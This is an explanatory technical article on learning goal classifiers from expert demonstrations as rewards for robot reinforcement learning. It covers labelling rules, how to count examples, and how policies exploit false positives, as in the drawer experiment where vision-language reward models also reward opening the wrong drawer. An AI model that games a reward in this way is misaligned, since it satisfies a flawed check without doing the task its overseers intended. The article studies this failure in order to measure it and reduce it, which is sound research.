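# Learning goal classifiers from expert trajectories, and how many expert examples they need

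## What a goal classifier is and how it serves as a reward

A goal classifier is a model that takes a state of the world, usually a camera image, and returns the probability that a given task has been achieved in it. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. Most of the research is in robotics. Unlike a video game, a robot's task in a kitchen or warehouse has no built-in score, and a classifier trained on examples of the finished task is one way to provide the reward. The examples usually come from an expert, a person who does the task or arranges its end result in front of the robot's cameras.

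### The learning problem

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm from images alone to put a book it was holding into any free slot on a shelf.

The *state* s is the situation at one moment: where the arm is, where the book is, which slots are free. The robot has only a camera image of it, and work in this field often uses "state" for the image too. An *action* a is a small movement of the gripper. The *policy*, π(a | s), is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. After every step the agent receives a *reward* r(s, a), and learning consists of adjusting the policy so that the expected total grows:

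J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The average runs over the trajectories the policy produces. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. Only the reward r specifies the task.

Engineers can sometimes write r by hand. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) did so in *SERL*, a software package for training robots, for the task of pushing a component into a circuit board. The gripper holds the component rigidly, so the gripper's position shows whether the component is in. Most tasks don't allow this shortcut. To reward a robot for shelving a book, a program must first find the book and the gaps on the shelf in the image, which is much of the perception problem that learning from images was meant to solve. Engineers have avoided this problem by adding sensors, such as an accelerometer on a door handle or a thermal camera over a pouring task, but each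 new task then needs its own equipment.

A hand-written reward can also be easy to compute but wrong. Singh and colleagues tried one for draping a cloth over a box, based on the distance between the gripper and its target position. The gripper went straight to the target without draping the cloth. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats an older textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt can collect unlimited reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

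### From a probability to a reward

People can recognise a shelved book much more easily than they can write a program to recognise one, and a goal classifier takes advantage of this. It estimates the probability p(y = 1 | s), where y = 1 means that the task is achieved in state s and y = 0 means that it is not. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) defines it in the same way, as the predicted probability that an observation shows a successful outcome.

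The classifier's probability estimates whether a state belongs to G, the set of all states that count as success. In the book task, G includes states where the book is in the left slot, in the right slot, or slightly tilted but in. A perfect classifier would return 1 for states in G and 0 for all others, and a trained one approximates that function from examples. A classifier can also take a whole trajectory as input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, includes this case in its account of goals as yes-or-no conditions. The book task would need a trajectory as input if the instruction were to shelve the book without touching its neighbours, since the last image may not show that a collision happened.

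Two ways of turning the probability into a reward are common. One is to take its logarithm, r(s) = log p(y = 1 | s). Suppose the classifier gives 0.001 for a book far from the shelf, 0.2 for a book at the mouth of a slot and 0.98 for a book in place. The rewards are then about −6.9, −1.6 and −0.02. A policy that only gets the book near the slot scores better than one that keeps it far from the shelf, so the policy can start learning before its first success. A classifier whose output jumps from near 0 to near 1 at a sharp boundary gives little guidance before the book reaches that boundary.

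The logarithm also has a reading in terms of probability. Adding up log-probabilities over an episode amounts to taking the logarithm of their product, so (treating the steps as separate events) the policy maximises the probability that the book is in place at *every* step. It should therefore get there early and stay. Fu and colleagues point out that this is often not what the user means. For a task that needs doing once, they derive a different rule for the value of an action:

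Q(s, a) = log( p + (1 − p) · E[exp V(s′)] )

Here p is the probability that the task is achieved now, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the log-probability of achieving it from s′ onward. If the book is not in yet, success depends on the states that follow.

The other common form is a threshold: the reward is 1 if the probability exceeds some cut-off and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), a system for teaching robots precise insertion tasks, sets the cut-off at 0.85, so the three book positions above earn 0, 0 and 1. Because partial progress earns no reward, the robot needs another way to reach its first successes, and *PAKT* uses human demonstrations for this. The advantage is that a merely plausible image earns nothing. Discounting still favours speed. The policy acts ten times a second with γ = 0.97, so a success that comes one second later is worth about a quarter less.

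Xie and colleagues combined the two by setting the reward to 0 below the threshold and to the probability above it. They did this because neural networks are often badly calibrated (a predicted probability of 0.7 need not mean success in 70% of such cases), and they wanted to give reward only for confident successes.

### What sets it apart from other ways of specifying a task

The simplest alternative to a classifier is to reward the policy for matching a photograph of the finished task. This fails for the book, which can go in any free slot, because a photograph shows only one. A policy rewarded for matching it will carry the book to that slot even when a free one is closer, whereas the policy that Singh and colleagues trained with a classifier usually chose the nearest. A goal state can also be loosened without training a classifier. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), a goal consists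 of a reference state and a list of the coordinates that matter, and success means being close enough to the reference on each of those. Leaving out the book's position along the shelf would come close to "any free slot". But this method needs a state with named coordinates, which a camera image doesn't provide.

Behaviour cloning uses no reward. It trains the policy to reproduce the expert's actions, as in the driving example in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), where the policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection. The method doesn't measure whether the attempt worked, and the expert's actions may not be the right ones for the robot. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Improving Robots* that a large image network takes time to compute, so the best action for a policy with this delay differs from what a person did at the controls. A goal classifier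 judges states rather than actions, so the robot can reach the goal in its own way.

Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to learning a goal classifier, since it also produces a reward. It looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, but many functions qualify. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that every behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. Demonstrations from one fixed environment still leave many candidates. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve this ambiguity in the standard theoretical setting, but demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect.

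Fu and colleagues place goal classifiers and inverse reinforcement learning in one framework. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert does the right thing at every step, so every step is evidence about the reward and the learner needs full demonstrations. A goal classifier assumes that only the outcome matters, so examples of the outcome are enough, and the expert need not know how to achieve it with a robot arm. However, these examples give the learner no information about anything except the outcome. If an expert always lifts a book clear of a vase on the way to the shelf, the learner can't discover this from pictures of the shelved book.

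### The frozen-classifier recipe

The basic procedure is short, and a lecture on reward learning in a Stanford course, Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, gives it in nearly this form:

1. Collect states in which the task is achieved and states in which it is not, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Train a binary classifier to predict the labels.
3. Freeze it, so that nothing changes it from here on.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

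In Johannsmeier and Narang's system, for example, an operator steers the arm through short runs before any policy training and holds down a button while the task counts as done. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples, and all others become negatives. This yields about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. Each task gets its own small classifier, which adds a few new layers to a ResNet-10, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-10 is left unchanged, and the new layers need only 100 optimisation steps. The operator then records 20 demonstrations, and the policy starts to learn, with the operator stepping in when an attempt goes wrong.

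The negatives include near misses because a classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a failure that it accepts as success, such as when the book leans against the front of the shelf but seems, from the camera's angle, to be in the slot. A *false negative* is a success that it rejects, such as when the book sits properly in the left slot but every positive example showed the right one. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Adding near misses to the negatives has the same effect if some of them look too much like real successes.

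In reinforcement learning, unlike in most uses of a classifier, these errors can't be weighed only by how often they occur on a test set. A false negative withholds reward for a success, which slows learning or steers the policy to the right-hand slot. A false positive rewards a failure, and because training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, even a rare false positive can teach the policy to repeat the failure. This is called exploitation, and it occurs on real hardware. *CriticHack* (2026) reports more wrong-object failures in robot trials after training on a learned reward than after training on a task-completion reward.

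Much therefore depends on step 1. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models, observes that a success judge can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover. But nobody can list in advance every way of failing to shelve a book.

### What counts as one example

How much work the recipe asks of the expert is surprisingly hard to read off from the papers, because they count in different units.

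| Unit | What the person supplies | A count from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | A label on one image from a recording | Johannsmeier and Narang used about 4,500 per task |
| Success example | One state or image with the task achieved | Singh and colleagues gave 80 for the book task |
| Demonstration | The whole task, recorded from start to finish | Johannsmeier and Narang recorded 20 per task |
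| Label query | A yes or no about one state that the robot reached | Singh and colleagues answered 75 for the book task |
| Correction | A takeover of the controls in the middle of an attempt | Johannsmeier and Narang report a cumulative count of 3,325 for inserting a memory module |

A goal classifier's training set can look much larger when counted in data points than in trajectories. For HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system whose reward recipe Johannsmeier and Narang follow, Luo, Xu and colleagues typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative data points (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They estimate that this corresponds to about ten trajectories of ten seconds each, and collecting it took around five minutes.

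"100 examples" means little without a unit. A hundred frames at ten per second are ten seconds of a single recording, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A hundred success examples could be a hundred separate arrangements of book and shelf, which a person can set up by hand and photograph without moving the robot. They could also be the last ten states of ten demonstrations, since Sharma and colleagues take their success examples from the ends of recordings. A hundred demonstrations would take 12 to 20 minutes at the pace Johannsmeier and Narang report (between 146 and 243 seconds for 20), and would require an operator practised enough to steer the arm through the task. A hundred label queries require no skill in operating the robot, but someone has to be available to answer them while it trains.

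Corrections are the hardest to compare. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also trains robots with a person standing by, measures them as the average share of steps in an episode that the human controls. The 3,325 in the table is the area under a curve of the intervention rate over all of training, so it may not be the number of times the operator took hold of the arm. Corrections also make demonstrations harder to count, because both HIL-SERL and Johannsmeier and Narang's system add the corrected stretches to the stored demonstrations. A policy that began with 20 demonstrations has therefore learned from much more expert behaviour by the end of training.

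The number of examples a classifier needs for a new task can leave out supervision from other tasks. Xie and colleagues' classifier needs only five success examples for a new task, but it has first trained on labelled successes and failures from many others. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) describes a method that learns from success examples without a separate classifier, so using the examples to train a classifier is a design choice.

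A classifier can be accurate on held-out data and still make a poor reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues report that their classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy on held-out data, but that data consists of images that people collected. Reward quality, meaning how well a policy does the intended task after training on the reward, depends on images that do not exist until the policy produces them. In the shelf example, 80 pictures of books in slots may be enough to tell a shelved book from an empty gripper but too few to tell it from a book leaning in front of the gap. How few expert examples, in any of these units, can yield a reward that is safe to train on?

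## Taking success examples from expert trajectories

Counting the success examples in a demonstration requires a rule for deciding which frames show success, because most don't. If an expert takes 12 seconds to shelve a book, a recording at ten frames per second has 120 frames, and the book may be in its slot in only the last three. A goal classifier trained with all 120 as positives would learn to label reaching for the book as success. The method in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* also fails when its success examples are random frames from demonstrations.

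### Three labelling rules

The simplest rule, used by Sharma and colleagues, takes the last K frames of each demonstration as positives. It requires no labelling beyond choosing K, but it assumes that every demonstration ends with at least K frames of success. Their system also uses the earlier frames as positives for another classifier, whose reward trains the robot to undo the task so that it can practise again. If K is too small, that classifier's positives wrongly include some frames with the book already in its slot.

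A person can instead mark the moment of success. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned video simulator, labels every frame from the first annotated success onward as positive. It labels earlier frames and all frames of failed attempts as negative. Each classifier takes as input only the current images from three cameras, and stays frozen while the policy trains. Successful frames are rare, so the training procedure samples them more often. Without some such correction, a classifier that labeled every frame negative would be right on 117 of the 120 frames in the book example.

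For their six real-robot tasks, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifiers by applying this rule to a policy's attempts rather than to expert demonstrations. They used 120 attempts per task, and the policy had learned from 100 demonstrations per task. It succeeded in about 39% of evaluation trials, so the attempts probably included many failures. If the rule were applied to expert recordings, the only negatives would be the early frames.

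The rule also assumes that success stays visible once it is reached. One of the six tasks is pressing a button. If the button springs back, the frames after the press show an unpressed button, but the rule still labels them positive. The same error occurs if a book falls out of its slot a second after it is placed there.

The third option is to have a language model mark which expert states are successes. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward as a Python program instead of a neural network. A language model writes candidate programs, the system scores each one on how well it separates expert states from negative states, and the model revises the better candidates after seeing states they misclassified. By default, every expert state counts as positive. In an optional step, the language model reads the demonstrations and picks out the states that solve the task, and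 the rest count as negatives.

Sapora and colleagues gave the model this option on three tasks in an Android clock app, such as setting a timer, using 28 human demonstrations and about 800 negative recordings from other apps. They didn't need it in BabyAI, a set of simulated grid mazes with written instructions, because each episode there ends at the moment of success. They took only the last state, which is the last-K rule with K = 1.

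A language model can mark success without an annotator, and it can handle recordings in which the user sets the timer and then goes back to the home screen. But the model has to infer the task from the recordings, and its interpretation then defines success. The program it produced for the timer task gives the full reward as soon as the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running. This is a false positive if the user wanted the countdown to start. A comment in the code records the choice, so a person reading the program could catch it.

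Little evidence shows which labelling rule is best. The average success rate of Zhou and colleagues' policy rose from 39.2% to 55.8% after training on their classifiers' rewards, with 20 trials per task. The Android rewards classified held-out recordings perfectly, but the held-out set had only about six demonstrations, and calculator and timer screens are easy to tell apart. Neither group changed the labelling rule while keeping everything else fixed, so these results show only that the rules can work.

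### Why endings can be enough

The formal argument for using only endings comes from Fu and colleagues. They describe a task as an event that happens at each step with some probability, such as "the book is in a slot", and distinguish different things a user may want from it. An *ALL query* asks for the event to happen at every step. This suits a task like balancing on a unicycle. An *ANY query* asks for it to happen at least once. (There is also an *AT query*, for an event at one given time.) The value of taking action a in state s is then:

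ALL: Q(s, a) = log p + log E[exp V(s′)]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p + (1 − p) · E[exp V(s′)] )

The ANY rule is the one given earlier for a task that needs doing once. The symbols mean the same, except that V(s′) is the log-probability that the rest of the trajectory meets whichever request the user made. Under ALL, the event has to happen now and at every later step, so the two probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Under ANY, the event either happens now, or doesn't happen now and has to happen later.

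Suppose the event has probability p = 0.2 now, and the rest of the trajectory meets the request with probability 0.9. ALL gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and ANY gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. If the book is still on the table, p = 0, so ALL gives 0 whatever happens afterwards, while ANY gives 0.9.

This difference is the formal basis for the earlier contrast between goal classifiers and inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues identify with the ALL query. If the expert is satisfying an ALL query, the event was already happening in the first frame, when the hand was only reaching for the book. The event must therefore be something like "this is the right thing to be doing now" rather than "the book is in a slot", and every frame is a positive example of it. An expert satisfying an ANY query only has to make the event true once, so the frames before that moment are not examples of it,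 and a set of end states is enough.

The ANY derivation assumes that the examples are states from the first step at which the event happens. That gives one frame per demonstration, fewer than the labelling rules collect, and the gripper is probably still around the book in that frame. Labelling every frame from the first success onward includes this frame, but the last-K rule misses it if the recording continues too long afterwards. The later frames are correctly labelled as successes as long as the book stays in place, but they change what a typical success example looks like.

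The choice of query can also change behaviour. Fu and colleagues tested this with hand-written event probabilities to rule out errors from a learned classifier. In a simulated task where an arm throws a block at a target, the block's average distance from the target was almost the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY, 0.59 for ALL), but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. They attribute this to ALL penalising every step spent away from the target, whereas ANY allows a worse average in exchange for one close approach. With five trials and a spread of about 0.2, this is weak evidence. The gap is larger in a second task, with a simulated running robot, but the reported minimum distance under ALL exceeds the reported average, so those figures are hard to interpret. When the researchers learned the event from success states alone, the policies ended about equally close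 to the goal under either query.

As written, the ANY equation keeps the policy seeking the event after it has happened. That doesn't matter in BabyAI, where the episode ends once the event happens. Zhou and colleagues get the same effect as ending the episode by keeping the reward on once the classifier detects a success and leaving all later steps out of the policy's training.

The final state of an expert trajectory is not enough when success depends on how the agent reached it. One BabyAI task asks the agent to open two doors in a given order. The final state looks the same whichever door was opened first, and Sapora and colleagues report that the language model often proposed rewards that ignored the order. In another task the agent has to move two balls into each other's rooms, and some of the proposed reward functions rewarded the agent for picking up the balls and dropping them anywhere.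 Here the final state does show where the balls are, but there was no example of a ball dropped in the wrong place. Sapora and colleagues expect a suitable negative trajectory to fix both errors, though for the doors the reward program would also have to remember earlier states.

One recording can also provide success examples for several stages of a task. Zhou and colleagues divided the task of packing a phone in a box into four stages: positioning the base, placing the phone, turning and handing over the lid, and closing the box. They annotated the stage boundaries and trained one classifier per stage. A policy trained on a reward for the whole task packed the phone in 10 of 20 trials, and one trained with all four stage rewards did so in 11. The stage rewards increased successful phone placements from 11 to 18 out of 20, but more attempts then failed at the lid. Success reached 15 out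 of 20 only when training attempts also started equally often from each of the four stages.

### Mislabelled and repeated frames

Suppose an expert records 50 demonstrations of the book task and the last-K rule runs with K = 5, giving 250 positives. If the book is in its slot only in the last three frames of each recording, two positives per recording are mislabelled, for a total of 100, or 40%.

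These errors are worse than random ones, because they all fall on the moment just before success, when the book is at the mouth of the slot. That is the near miss the classifier most needs to reject. How much damage they do depends on the negatives. A well-fitted classifier returns, for images of a given kind, the share of such images that had a positive label in training. With 100 mislabelled near misses and n similar images among the negatives, the output for a near miss is

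100 / (100 + n)

The classifier outputs 0.1 with 900 such negatives and 0.5 with 100. With fewer than 18, its output exceeds 0.85, the cut-off that Johannsmeier and Narang use, so a book at the mouth of the slot gets the full reward.

Setting K = 3 would remove the errors and leave 150 correct positives, but a single K has to be small enough for the demonstration with the shortest success. Marking when each demonstration first succeeds gives the same 150 frames but requires 50 time stamps. These must be precise, because at ten frames per second, marking each success 0.2 seconds early adds two wrong frames per demonstration, which again gives 100 errors in 250 frames.

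Correct labels still leave the problem that the frames repeat each other. The 250 positives come from only 50 independent endings, and within an ending the frames are a tenth of a second apart. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent examples a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = N / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

N is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same ending. With ρ = 0.9, the 250 frames are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Doubling K to 10 gives 500 frames, which are equivalent to about 55 independent ones.

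Repetition can also inflate test accuracy. If a random tenth of the frames is set aside for testing, almost every test frame has a near-identical neighbour in the training set. Holding out whole demonstrations, as Sapora and colleagues did on Android, avoids this but leaves few test examples. A fifth of 50 demonstrations is only ten endings, so misjudging one lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Sharma and colleagues randomly crop and shift the classifier's training images, which makes it less dependent on exact pixel positions. However, shifting a picture of a book in the left slot doesn't produce an example of a book in another slot.

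### What expert recordings leave out

An expert shelves the book every time, so the recordings contain no failures. The early frames can serve as negatives, but they show a hand reaching or a book in the air, never a near miss such as a book leaning against the front of the shelf. A test set from the same kind of source will lack near misses too, so it won't reveal the problem. On BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues found that eight expert trajectories per task were enough for perfect accuracy, and that a single negative trajectory gave 95% accuracy if there were enough expert ones. But the negatives in both training and testing came from an untrained agent acting roughly at random, which seldom comes close to succeeding. The number of negatives may have mattered little because they were all easy to classify.

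Policy training is a harder test, and the results were mixed. When trained on many BabyAI tasks at once, a policy using the learned reward succeeded 92% of the time, against 95% for one using the true reward. GAIL, an older imitation method that trains a neural classifier against the policy, reached 31% with 2,000 expert trajectories per task. But the language model may have seen published BabyAI code during training, so Sapora and colleagues built three new tasks. The policy learned much from the true reward on only one of them, opening the door that matches a key's colour. On that task, it succeeded 79% of the time with the true reward and 35% with the learned reward.

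The obvious remedy is to add failures. Zhou and colleagues labelled their policy's failed attempts as negatives, but they did not test how much of the improvement came from this. Fu and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Their classifier failed on two of three simulated tasks when its only negatives came from a random policy, and succeeded once it kept learning from the current policy's states.

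Demonstrations also cover few starting positions. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of this on a cube-lifting task by recording all the demonstrations from a narrow set of starts. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 85% of trials from familiar starts and 8% from unfamiliar ones. After the robot had practised on its own with a reward learned from the last K frames, it succeeded in 100% and 82% of trials, respectively. A lifted cube looks much the same wherever it began, so a classifier trained on endings can reward success from starts that the expert never showed. Practice also helped by bringing the robot into unfamiliar positions, and people reset the scene during the first half hour to vary the cube's placement. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the learned reward, the practice and the resets.

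The expert's habits are a subtler problem. Suppose the expert always opens the gripper and draws the arm back before stopping the recording. Then every positive example from the last few frames shows a retracted arm, and a classifier can fit its labels using only the arm's position. A policy could then collect the reward by retracting the arm with the book still on the table.

Whether the classifier learns this shortcut again depends on the negatives. The arm is usually also clear of the shelf at the start of a demonstration, so labelling early frames as negative discourages the shortcut, unless the expert parks the arm somewhere else at the end. Failed attempts that end with the arm drawn back would discourage it more strongly. Labelling frames as positive from the first success onward should also help, because the positives then include frames in which the gripper is still next to the book.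 These are expectations based on how the labels arise, not measured effects.

Such a shortcut is hard to see in a neural classifier, but one of the reward programs from Sapora and colleagues shows what it can look like. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where the reward has to apply throughout the motion, the program adds a bonus when the sixth number in the state is positive. The reason given in the accompanying comment is that expert states typically have a positive value there, with no mention of what the number measures. Policies trained on the learned rewards for this robot scored almost as well as those trained on the true reward (2,143 against 2,212), so a statistical regularity in the expert's states can make a usable reward as long as it remains correlated with doing the task.

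## How a policy exploits a classifier's false positives

A statistical regularity in the expert's states stops working as a reward once the policy finds a way to produce it without doing the task. Training makes this likely because the policy is rewarded every time it reaches a failure that the classifier wrongly accepts, whereas the same error in a test set counts as only one misclassified image.

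Suppose there are 300 distinct ways to fail at shelving a book, and the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, independently of the others. On a test set that samples these failures evenly, it would reject about 99% of them. But the chance that it accepts at least one of the 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the policy finds a failure that the classifier accepts, it can repeat that failure in every attempt. The false positive rate on the states the policy visits then rises from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the classifier has not changed.

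The search also takes the policy to states unlike any in the training data. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this in a small grid world with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. They learned a reward from comparisons between pieces of trajectories from a policy that mostly stayed in that room. The data covered little of the outer room, and the neural network gave some states there spuriously high rewards. They then froze the reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. Some did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. When they averaged the rewards from five separately trained networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The averaged reward varied less outside the data, so it had fewer high peaks for a policy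 to exploit.

A second experiment, with a simulated running robot, suggests that training data made up mostly of good behaviour can make a reward worse. When McKinney and colleagues trained the original policy for longer between rounds of labelling, it improved, but new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. They hypothesise that the later data came almost entirely from successful running, so it gave the reward little information about how an untrained policy moves. Longer training had no significant effect in the grid world. These rewards were learned from comparisons rather than success examples, but expert demonstrations also consist mostly of good behaviour.

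### When most rewards are false

Successes are rare early in training, so even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false rewards. Suppose that 0.1% of the states a policy visits are successes, and the classifier accepts all of them plus 1% of the failures. Out of 100,000 states:

- 100 are successes, and all 100 earn a reward.
- 99,900 are failures, and 999 of them earn a reward.

Of the 1,099 rewards, 999 (about 91%) are false, even though the classifier labels about 99% of the states correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, only about 1% of the states it accepts would be failures.

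To keep false rewards to 10% of the total, the classifier could accept at most 11 of the 99,900 failures, a rate of about 0.011%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would require testing the classifier on about 27,000 independent failures with no errors. The HIL-SERL recipe typically uses 1,000 negative data points, many of them neighbouring frames and so not independent.

If the policy improves until 20% of its states are successes and the false positive rate stays at 1%, only about 4% of rewards are false. Random errors therefore matter less as training goes on. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested random errors on a robot-arm reaching task. In some runs they flipped negative rewards to positive with a set probability, and in others they flipped positive rewards to negative. The policy could learn the task even with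 a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

Either kind of random error, occurring with probability p, multiplies the average difference between the rewards for success and failure by 1 − p. Neither changes which states earn the most on average, so the rarity of success probably explains much of the difference in their effects. False positives outnumber the few true rewards, whereas false negatives only make true rewards rarer.

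A trained classifier's errors do more damage than random ones, because it wrongly accepts the same leaning book every time. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared errors tied to fixed places in simulated games. One version of the reward was missing at some places where the agent should have earned it. Another kept all the correct rewards but added a small one-off reward at places where the agent should have earned nothing. The extra rewards did more harm than the missing ones.

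Huang and colleagues also trained agents on rewards from vision-language models, which scored how well the agent's behaviour matched a written instruction. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had to fetch a key and leave the room was rewarded for falling off cliffs. In a navigation task, agents trained with one or the other of two such rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for agents with no learned reward and 55.5 for agents given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. These experiments used older models such as CLIP, and the researchers chose tasks where true rewards were very rare, which they acknowledge may exaggerate the harm of false positives.

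False negatives can also slow learning. *TinyV* (2025) studies language models trained on a verifier's judgments of their answers. In its theoretical analysis, the policy improves less per step when the verifier rejects correct answers.

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the acceptance threshold, though this can also reject more real successes. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only if a vision-language model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled trajectories, this produced far fewer false positives than asking the model for a yes or no. But 40 trajectories are too few to measure a 1% error rate, and a threshold can't filter out a failure that scores as high as a success.

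Huang and colleagues combined a threshold with a deduction for rewards that occur too often. The agent receives their reward once per instruction, and it equals 1 minus the fraction of recent time steps at which the score passed the threshold. It raised the navigation score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the score in a survival game from 9.4 to 8.0.

### How a penalty on drift changes behaviour

Many training methods penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces trajectory τ, and π(τ) the probability under the new policy. The training objective is then

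Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different the two policies are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, take the derivative with respect to each π(τ), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

r(τ) − β log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp( r(τ) / β ) / Z

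where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new frequency of a behaviour is proportional to its old frequency times exp(score/β).

Suppose a robot has to open one particular drawer. Initially, 17.2% of its attempts succeed, 14.1% open the wrong drawer and 68.7% fail in some other way. The reward gives 0.7 to any opened drawer, right or wrong, and 0.2 to the other failures. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

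| Outcome | Initial share | exp(score/β) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 4.06 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 4.06 | 0.57 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.49 | 1.02 | 45% |

Success and the wrong behaviour both become more common, while other failures become less common. Someone who monitored only the success rate would think the reward works. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the shares become 54%, 44% and 1.5%.

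A failure can become more common even if it scores lower than success. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average over all attempts, which is only 0.36 in this example. The problem is worse if the failure scores slightly higher than success. If the wrong drawer scored 0.75, the success rate would rise to 30% at β = 0.5 and 42% at β = 0.1, then fall to 9% at β = 0.02, where the wrong drawer would account for 91% of attempts.

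### The drawer experiment

The percentages in the example come from *CriticHack*, which studied this effect in simulation and on a real robot. In the simulated task, an arm has to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt that fails the task but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. *CriticHack* determined outcomes from the simulator's drawer positions, which the reward model did not receive.

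The main reward was the success probability from Robometer, a general vision-language model trained to judge robot videos. Robometer took the instruction and eight camera frames as input and stayed frozen. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then made 5,040 attempts in each training run. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a true reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tested RoboReward-8B (Lee and Wagenmaker, *RoboReward*, 2026), which was built from large collections of real-robot recordings. They tested all policies on the same 512 episodes.

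| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points on either side. Since the task, starting policy and training method were the same throughout, the reward must have caused the difference. The Robometer and completion figures each pool five training runs. With three more runs for each, Robometer's wrong-object failure rate was still 8.3 points (±3.3) higher than the true reward's.

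A common accuracy check gave no warning. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850 for successes against all failures but only .539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average over the types of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, so

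(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 ≈ .850

Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. Its average score was .64 for successes and .61 for wrong-object failures. The other failures averaged about .18, and because they were easy to recognise and made up 83% of the total, they obscured this weakness.

The researchers then changed the instruction but kept the same videos. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (.75) than those that opened the top one (.60). When it named a cup, every type of attempt scored below .02. Robometer could recognise that a video showed a drawer opening but did not reliably distinguish the drawer named in the instruction from another. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also documents cases in which vision-language reward models give the same trajectory contradictory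 rewards when the instruction is paraphrased.

The reweighting rule fits the drawer results fairly well. Given the initial attempts and the overall rise in score after training, it predicts increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The rule is less accurate for other rewards. For a reward that combined Robometer with a classifier, it predicted a 27.7-point increase in success, but the policy gained 15.5 points. This is partly because the rule only changes how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also produce new ones.

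Stronger optimisation led to the collapse that the rule predicts when failures score higher than successes. In a restricted version of the experiment, the trainable part of the policy only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which made the robot move differently. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

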